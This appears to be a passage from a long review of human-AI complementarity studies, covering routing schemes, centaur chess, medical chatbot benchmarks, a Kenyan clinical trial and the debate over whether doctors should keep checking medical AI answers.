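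Computer scientists call a more general version of routing "learning to defer". Software learns from past cases to predict whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a new one. This requires records of the person's decisions, the AI's decisions and the right answers. Jain and colleagues point out that the usual methods also treat people's accuracy as fixed, although the raters in their own study improved by more than 7 points.

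People's accuracy also changes with what they see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky calculated that a standard method based on unaided accuracy would have predicted 61% accuracy for people warned that a statement was probably false. Those people were right 73% of the time. A system that relied on the prediction might have taken cases away from people who could handle them.

### Combining independent answers by formula

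Another option is to have a formula combine the person's and the AI's answers, with no discussion between them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases.

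The researchers first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned points equal to its source's weight divided by its position on that source's list. For example, an AI with a weight of 1.2 might list pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists only the blood clot. Pneumonia gets 1.2 points and the blood clot gets 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the combined list puts the blood clot first, even though the AI has the larger weight and ranked pneumonia first.

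Mixed groups of physicians and AI models did better than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. Their advantage over groups of models shows that the physicians contributed something additional models did not. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a single physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases.

The formula needs members who make different errors, and past cases with known answers to set the weights. It can't produce a diagnosis that no member listed, and the weights may be wrong once a developer updates the model. The models in this study are also old, and newer ones may miss fewer diagnoses that physicians would catch. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians and an AI compared their analyses instead of combining them by formula, and the physicians did slightly worse than the AI.

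Combining people's answers with the AI's by formula also takes a person's time on every case. The best formula Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could fit was right on 75.3% of statements. Routing was right on 74.9%, and people judged only the uncertain statements.

### Quiz teams with AI members

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, a team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16 that other people had built with models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

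In the fast part of the game, an agent could buzz in and answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Players could mute an agent they didn't trust. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. But teams rarely muted at the best moment, and this part of the study didn't compare them with agents playing alone.

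The team score of 81.7% comes from a slower part of the game. The players agreed on an answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Right answer from the players or either agent | 81.2% |
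| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The last two rows show that teams sometimes found an answer that neither the players nor the agents had given at first. Players also seem to have been good at recognising right answers that they couldn't recall, which makes trivia a favourable task for this arrangement.

The question writers made the test even more favourable to teams by designing questions around the different weaknesses of people and AI. The agents' accuracy also ranged from 30% to 80%, so an organiser who gave every question to the strongest agent might have done nearly as well as the teams. When one agent repeated the players' own wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Different agents' confidence scores weren't comparable, so they were little help in choosing between answers.

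### Narrowing the options and splitting the task

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 1,600 people tried to stop a wildfire from spreading across a grid. An AI scored each burning square by how useful it would be to put it out next, and players could choose only from the squares whose scores were close to the best one.

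People who had to choose their moves from the AI's shortlist scored 29.7% higher than people with a free choice and 2.3% higher than the AI alone. They never have to decide when to trust the AI, because the system sets how much freedom they have. But the method can work only if the shortlist usually includes the best move. The researchers tried about 45 settings for the length of the shortlist and reported the best, so the small lead over the AI may be an overestimate. They also call the game a toy task.

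*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested splitting questions into subtasks. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and answered them, people answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model assembled a final answer. On questions where the AI had low confidence, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for long texts and 10 points for factual searches. It made no difference on deception and lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test sets averaged only about 15 questions each.

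Splitting the task failed on deception. When asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split up the gardening advice, and nobody was asked about the suspicious behaviour. Splitting a task works only if the parts can be separated and together still answer the original question. Over the whole set of questions, this arrangement beat the AI by only 0.3 points.

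### Gains over both baselines

The table gives gains in percentage points, except for the wildfire game, where they are percentages of the score.

| Study | Arrangement | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Routing to unaided raters | +8.7 | +1.6 |
| Jain and colleagues | Routing to raters with evidence | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky | Routing to people with the AI's probability | +6.0 | +1.6 |
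| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | Routing to unaided raters | +19.4 | +0.4, not detectable |
| Gor and colleagues | Players choose after seeing two AI answers | +38.9 | +4.1 over the hindsight pick |
| Straitouri and colleagues | AI narrows the options | +29.7% | +2.3% |

The routing that failed would look like the most successful of the four if it were compared only with people. It gained 19 points over the raters because the AI was much better than they were and decided almost all of the questions.

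### Proposals without a full test

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their chest X-ray experiment that, unless radiologists stop making the mistakes described earlier, hospitals should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have also argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI. This only works if the AI's predictions reliably show which scans it can handle. If the AI confidently clears a scan with a tumour, no radiologist will look at it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best design from their data but didn't test it on new cases. The similar design for checking Wikipedia statements beat both humans alone and AI alone, which makes the proposal more plausible.

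*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the peer review of scientific papers into ten aspects and asks people only about selected ones. The test was retrospective, so no reviewers worked this way. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose switching between two AI models. One agrees with people where they are confident, to keep their trust, so it can't correct their confident mistakes. The other specialises in cases where they are unsure. Switching between the two raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, but the researchers simulated how people would respond to the advice.

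Training people to use AI advice has the least direct evidence. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring called teaching people to reason about an AI's probabilities "a hard task". Practice seems to help. When the two quiz agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to training and compared their results with the AI alone.

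In the experiment with Wikipedia statements, 16% of the statements participants called definitely true were false, even though they learned the right answer after every statement. The researchers estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own judgment would have added 1.7 points to their accuracy, and correcting their distrust of the AI only 0.1. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), more confident people also handed fewer tasks to the AI. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight. A course that teaches people to doubt themselves might therefore help amateurs but do little for specialists.

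## Has the human contribution shrunk as machines improved?

The routing systems that beat both people and AI relied on models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. They beat the AI alone by only a few points, so a stronger model might well have erased that gain. Clinical prediction, chess and medical chatbots have a longer record of such comparisons.

### Clinicians and formulas

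In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. About 20 studies had made the comparison by then, and the formula did at least as well in all of them, even though the clinicians in several had extra information. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the total had reached 136 studies and that no more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians.

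Most of these studies had no assisted condition. Sawyer (1966), in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, reviewed 45 studies and distinguished collecting information from combining it. Clinicians who received a formula's prediction and could change it generally did no better than the formula. Using clinicians' own observations as inputs to the formula was more promising.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a three-arm study by Leli and Filskov. Clinicians used intelligence test results to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disorder. Leli and Filskov derived a rule from one set of patients and tested it on new ones.

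| Who judged | Without the rule's answer | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced clinicians | 63% | 68% |
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| The rule alone | 83% | |

The experienced clinicians closed 17 points of the 25-point gap between them and the rule (68%), and the others closed 5 of 20 (25%). Both shares fall within the range from the recent trials of doctors using language models. Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who can depart from a formula see too many exceptions to it, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

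The formulas were simple and barely improved over these decades, so this record can't show whether the human contribution shrinks as machines improve. It does show that people can fail to add anything to a weak machine, even when they have information it doesn't use.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs, or engines, have since become far stronger than people, so the interesting comparison is between an engine alone and a person using engines. In freestyle chess, players may use any programs and any helpers.

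Eight large freestyle chess tournaments took place between 2005 and 2008, and Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) say in *Modeling the Centaur* that a human-computer team won every one. That claim is slightly too strong, because the winner of the second tournament, Zorchamp, used Hydra, a dedicated chess machine, and it is unclear how much a person contributed. But Nickel (2014), who organised a later tournament, agrees in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that teams generally had the edge in those years.

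In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine, to evaluate the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines alone from the same period. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the move that Stockfish preferred, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Agreement with Stockfish partly reflects a similar style of play, so the teams' advantage in quality was probably smaller than their share of the top places suggests.

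By 2014 the teams' advantage was modest. In Nickel's tournament, 30 entrants could choose before each round to play as a team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5.

| Engine playing alone | Games | Team wins | Draws | Team losses | Team's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
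| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Cryptic, a private engine on powerful computers | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |

The teams also had the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of the 96 games. Weighting the two colours equally cuts their share of the points from 55.7% to about 54.4%. If teams and engines had been equally strong, a split of wins at least as uneven as 24 to 13 would have happened about one time in ten. Against the engine with the best hardware, the teams had no lead. But a team led by Anson Williams won the event, with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

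People were sometimes the weak point. In one of the team games, Erdogan Günes had a winning attack but traded pieces into a drawn ending because several engines rated the two options about equal. Houdini rated the attack higher only after 80 minutes of analysis. So in 2014 there was still something for a person to find, but Günes trusted the engines and missed it.

In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best human-engine team third. One tournament can't show exactly when teams lost their advantage, because entrants used different hardware and nobody ran a controlled match. The teams' advantage appears to have been clear until about 2008, small by 2014 and hard to find after that.

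Correspondence chess players may use engines and have days for each move, which gives them more time to contribute. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how that contribution has changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one earlier game, the engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards saw that a different rook move led to a winning one, which engines at the time could not judge. Then engines based on neural networks arrived. Hans Berliner had won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

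Tani (2026) notes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games in the 34th final, which began in December 2024, had finished by August 2026, all as draws. Uneventful draws may finish first, so some of the remaining games could be decisive. Draws between teams also don't prove that the people are useless, because if chess is a draw with good play, the results wouldn't show it even if a person improved the engine's moves.

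### Two generations of medical chatbots

OpenAI's HealthBench, a May 2025 benchmark, compared people, AI and people with AI for two generations of models. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 doctors helped to write the criteria for scoring replies. Doctors wrote some replies without AI and others after seeing a model's answers, which they could improve.

Physicians alone scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians given model answers to start from improved on the answers of models available in September 2024 but not on those of the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1, so strong complementarity had disappeared within about seven months.

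o3 still had plenty of room to improve, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on the full benchmark, up from 0.32 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The physicians either didn't see what was missing or didn't know which additions would earn points.

The test favours AI in some ways. Doctors don't normally write chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and thorough replies tend to meet more criteria. The grader was GPT-4.1, one of the models under test, although it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. These problems could explain why physicians alone scored so badly, but they explain less well why the benefit of physicians' editing vanished between two generations of models, because both were graded the same way.

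The 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, doesn't repeat the key part of the experiment, because its physicians worked without AI. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 points for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Hicks and colleagues explain that about a third of the tasks came from physicians deliberately trying to make models fail, so the models' lead might be larger on routine work.

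In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers primary care cases, physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for choosing tests, and the five AI systems scored between 72.1 and 90.3. Physicians' plans for tests or treatment were poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the best-scoring model. These results also leave open whether the human contribution has shrunk, because they compare physicians alone with AI alone.

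In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), accuracy among 46 dermatology physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the answers and sources of an AI system called CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Physicians still benefit from recent AI, but this gain doesn't show whether they add to what the AI can do alone.

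### How far does the trend generalise?

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, argued that chess and Go set a discouraging precedent for human-machine teams. In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern estimated that such teams were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. A reader objected that we can learn little about other work from games with fixed options and complete information. Gwern replied that the people who had used chess to predict a lasting partnership should have thought of that first. This is a fair criticism of those people, but it doesn't answer the objection.

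A more general argument for the trend assumes that a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, that their errors are independent of the AI's, and that the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Cases only the person gets right | Cases only the AI gets right | Limit on wrongly overruling the AI, relative to rightly overruling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 18% | 0.44 |
| 96% | 3.2% | 19.2% | 0.17 |
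| 99% | 0.8% | 19.8% | 0.04 |

The person is equally skilled in the first and last rows, but in the last row they can add much less and must be far more careful about when to intervene.

However, the AI can reach 99% only if it has the information it needs. Suppose one case in ten depends on a fact the AI never receives, so it has to guess between two answers. Its accuracy then can't rise above 95%, however good the model becomes. A person who has the fact, and knows when it matters, could add up to 5 points. Chess has no such cases, because both sides see the whole board. In HealthBench, the physician and the model read the same conversation. At the bedside, a physician can learn things the AI doesn't, at least until hospitals give AI the same access to patients.

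Meehl's studies of clinicians showed that having extra information isn't enough. Sawyer's distinction suggests that people could use it better by recording what they observe and letting the machine weigh it. People would still contribute without having to judge when the machine is wrong, but an AI that can question patients could also do some of this work.

A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein shows why that judgment gets harder. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human chess players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program picked one of their moves. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 points per game on their own. The team scored 0.54 when the third program had been trained on the results of their games. As Leela became stronger, the team's advantage over Leela shrank and then disappeared.

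A hypothetical chooser that could simulate how each move would turn out still gained a lot from Maia's moves, even in the most unequal teams. This suggests that the weaker partner offered good moves that nobody could reliably identify. The result probably overstates the potential, because this chooser also knew exactly how the opponent would reply.

People's abilities change as well. Top chess players have probably become stronger by studying with engines, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, freestyle and engine tournaments and found that skill at working with engines was unrelated, or negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. A field might therefore need different experts to work with AI, and a trial that recruits the best unaided performers could miss them.

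People's skills can also fade when they use AI. Margondai and colleagues describe an observational study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed, so the fall may not reflect lost skill.

Lists of what people still do better than AI go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues described ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, as one of the more durable human advantages. When the set appeared in 2025, the best AI systems scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of attempts. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

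### What newer models would do to older trials

Most published three-arm trials tested models that are now well behind the best. If the trials were repeated today, the AI's lead over people alone would probably be wider. The main reason it might not be is that people's ordinary tools have improved too, since search engines now often show AI-written answers.

In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's lead over the weaker Llama was smaller when people used the models than when the models worked alone. If that pattern holds, people would probably gain more from assistance as models improve, but fall further behind the AI alone.

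The results most likely to change with newer models are those from trials in which people beat the AI. The rheumatology students' lead over GPT-4o came from one case that the model usually got wrong, and a newer model might get it right. Newer models will probably pass some of the *CentaurEval* programming tasks alone. In routing, the gain depends on whether people still do better than a newer model on the cases where it is unsure.

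The UK trial with members of the public is the most likely exception. More medical knowledge in the chatbot would hardly have helped, but users of a newer chatbot that asked better questions and gave clearer advice might close much of the gap.

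## What does an AI-alone win justify in practice?

If newer models keep widening the AI's lead, hospitals will have to decide whether doctors should still check its answers. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that these checks may soon make care worse. They think language models already rival or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases.

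They infer that AI alone will also outperform doctors who use it. According to Medical Economics, they rely partly on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people alone. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who overrule an AI that good would probably add more errors than they remove. But in the trials with doctors described earlier, the AI alone scored between 44% and 92%. It made plenty of mistakes that doctors could have caught, and the case for leaving doctors out depends on how rarely they caught them.

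Emanuel and his co-authors are more cautious than the headlines, expecting autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. epocrates quotes them as writing that their conclusion is "unsettling but seems probable". They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic run by his son Neal, who is also a co-author. These ties are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't refute it.

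John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied that some of the cited studies are simulations instead of blinded experiments and that some contradict the conclusion (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). The first objection is muddled, because researchers can blind a simulation, as Goh and colleagues did. The problem with the simulations is that they didn't involve real patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol made this point more directly when he called the case for AI "unproven". Neither reply shows that the forecast for 2030 is wrong.

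### From a written case to a patient

The physician Robert Wachter agreed that AI will often outperform doctors who work from the same curated facts, but doubted that it could collect those facts from patients. He cited the UK trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) published a reply by Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, another of the JAMA co-authors. They objected that participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that a patient with the worst headache of their life would say so.

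This is a fair criticism of one part of the trial, but it doesn't explain why many chatbot users failed to adopt a correct answer that had come up in the conversation.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's, so AI alone beat assisted doctors with real patients. But better recommendations don't establish that patients would have recovered better.

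Other studies use the records of real patients. At emergency triage, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two experienced physicians, according to the magazine Reason. Someone had already examined these patients and recorded what mattered. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior researchers, told NPR (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that nobody on the team thinks the findings support replacing doctors. His colleague Adam Rodman doubted that the AI would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

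### What happened to patients in Kenya

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that doing better on measurable steps, such as diagnosis, doesn't always lead to better care. His example is a trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

The trial took place in 16 Kenyan clinics, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a GPT-4o assistant. This made it a cluster-randomized trial, with each officer's patients forming a cluster. The assistant read the officer's notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

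The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the assistant, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

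Physicians who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the assistant. A study that measured only these ratings would have reported a clear success. Nobody knows whether the outcome also improved. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant, so Ranji's conclusion that the process improved and the outcome did not is not quite accurate.

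Without an AI-alone arm, the trial also can't show whether the advice was unhelpful or the officers made little use of it. Reviewers of 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases, and the reviewers considered the officers' response unjustified in 72%. Emanuel could therefore cite the same trial as an example of clinicians wasting good advice. But as in the bail trial, nobody can observe what would have happened if the decisions had been different. An AI-alone arm would also have been hard to set up, because the assistant relied on what an officer had learned by questioning and examining the patient.

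### From average accuracy to rare disasters

The Kenyan patients had 33 hospitalizations and deaths in total, too few to compare the two groups precisely. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients.

A disaster-free record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers many cases. If an AI handles *n* cases without a disaster, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its disaster rate is about 3/*n*. After 500 such cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60 disasters a year in a clinic with 10,000 annual visits. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a disaster. One AI can also make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

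Doctors make dangerous mistakes too. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of 12 million misdiagnoses a year, although Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. The AI should have to match the doctors' rate of severe errors, not be perfect. For most tasks, researchers would have to measure both error rates.

### From a scored answer to a whole job

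In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls diagnosing irritable bowel syndrome as a medical student. The supervising physician agreed with the diagnosis but noticed the patient looking at the floor and asked what she was thinking. Her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. They talked for 15 minutes about her fears and screening. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have given the student and the supervisor the same mark. A chatbot could also ask patients what worries them, so the story shows a gap in the scoring more than a permanent limit of AI.

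Wachter compares doctors to doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out only afterwards what else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, but patients could die if doctors stay in charge of decisions that AI makes better than they do. That is a good reply if the same person has to both make the decisions and comfort the patient. The oncologist Vinay Prasad points out that different people could do these jobs, because a patient who needs a human touch doesn't necessarily need it from a specialist.

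A win on one task doesn't show that the AI would win on another. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah, and the company also offers an "AI doctor" that discusses symptoms and suggests diagnoses, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. Good results with renewals would be little evidence about how well the "AI doctor" works.

### From one version to the next

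Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time, because newer models will probably reason better. An AI-alone win in an exam will therefore usually still hold after a model update. A safety record carries over less reliably, because 30,000 cases handled safely by one version can't rule out a new fault in the next.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, suggested in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI that a device's competence could be assessed much as medical schools assess trainees. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the tests would compare devices with average clinicians, and that monitoring would continue after launch. The FDA's paper is not official guidance and proposes no change in policy, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device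 Discussion Paper* (2026) explains. Average clinicians may be too low a standard, because a device could beat clinicians working alone and still do worse than clinicians who use it.

### Reasons to keep a person that have nothing to do with accuracy

Someone has to be accountable for harm, and payment, regulation and liability in the US all assume a supervising human, according to epocrates. Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argue in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that this arrangement shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. They describe a doctor who judges a thyroid lump harmless when an AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to needless treatment, while rejecting it means extra paperwork, and liability if the AI was right. An alternative is to license AI as if it were a practitioner, which Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) discuss in *Software as a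 Medical Practitioner*.

Patients may also refuse to let a machine treat them. In the Axios article *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Respecting such a refusal requires making a doctor available to those patients, but it doesn't require a doctor to check the AI's answers for patients who are happy with it.

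People contesting a decision need someone who can listen to new facts and reverse it. Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026) summarises Arthur Sidney's argument that a human who is present has meaningful control only if they have the relevant information, the authority to intervene and the practical means to do so, and keep all three as the system changes.

Hospitals also need people who can notice that the AI has failed and take over. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those skills may be hard to keep. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) describes Thomas Smith's argument that each decision to follow better advice can be sensible, but a career of them erodes the judgment that human control depends on.

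Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), is less worried. He once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but the technology improved until they rarely had to. His reasoning doesn't apply when a hospital's computers are down.

Finally, someone has to oversee the AI, including whether it is pursuing the aims its developers intended, and be able to switch it off. Patients are not well equipped to do this. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors.

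### When the safeguard is only an appearance

A reviewer who can't improve the AI's answers may give people false confidence that mistakes will be caught. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports the scholar Price's argument that clinicians tend to trust automated recommendations and are often too rushed to check them carefully. A hospital might then monitor the AI less closely because it believes its doctors are checking the answers.

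An AI-alone win is a strong argument against having someone approve every answer, but a weaker one against other kinds of oversight. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with 10% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones on yes-or-no cases. If the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, letting the reviewer overrule it at every disagreement would lower accuracy, but the disagreements would still help identify answers to check further.

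| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Accuracy if the reviewer's answer always prevails |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 105 | 89.7% |
| 90% | 150 | 87.0% |

Letting this reviewer overrule the AI would do harm in both rows, but the reviewer is still a useful auditor. If an update lowered the AI's accuracy from 99% to 90%, disagreements would rise by far more than chance could explain, and the hospital would know to investigate. The audit would miss smaller changes, such as a rise in the AI's error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would increase disagreements only from about 100 to 102.

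### Evidence for removing, keeping or moving the human role

To justify removing people from individual decisions, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to the AI alone or to the best available care with a doctor, and compare their outcomes. They should decide in advance how large an increase in severe harm the trial must rule out. The safest places to start are narrow tasks where errors show up quickly, such as insulin dosing, because a wrong dose soon affects the patient's blood sugar, while a missed cancer may stay hidden for a year. In a 2023 trial that Medical Economics describes, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

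Keeping a doctor in charge of each decision is justified if doctors using the AI get better outcomes or make fewer severe errors than the AI alone, by enough to be worth the doctors' time. If the reason for keeping a doctor in charge is accountability or consent, researchers should test whether patients can get a decision explained or changed, since the doctor's presence doesn't guarantee either.

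The results may instead support moving people to other work. If reviewers make most of the AI's answers worse but do better than the AI on cases that software can identify in advance, the hospital should send reviewers those cases and let the AI handle the rest. A trial could also compare three arms: AI alone, AI with doctors who approve every answer, and AI with doctors who audit a sample of answers and hear appeals.

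Emanuel told Southwick that few such studies exist in real clinics because regulation, liability and payment stand in the way. Regulators who wait for better evidence before changing the rules may therefore wait a long time. Utah's prescription renewals could supply some of that evidence if the state tracks those patients and compares them with similar patients whose doctors renew their prescriptions.
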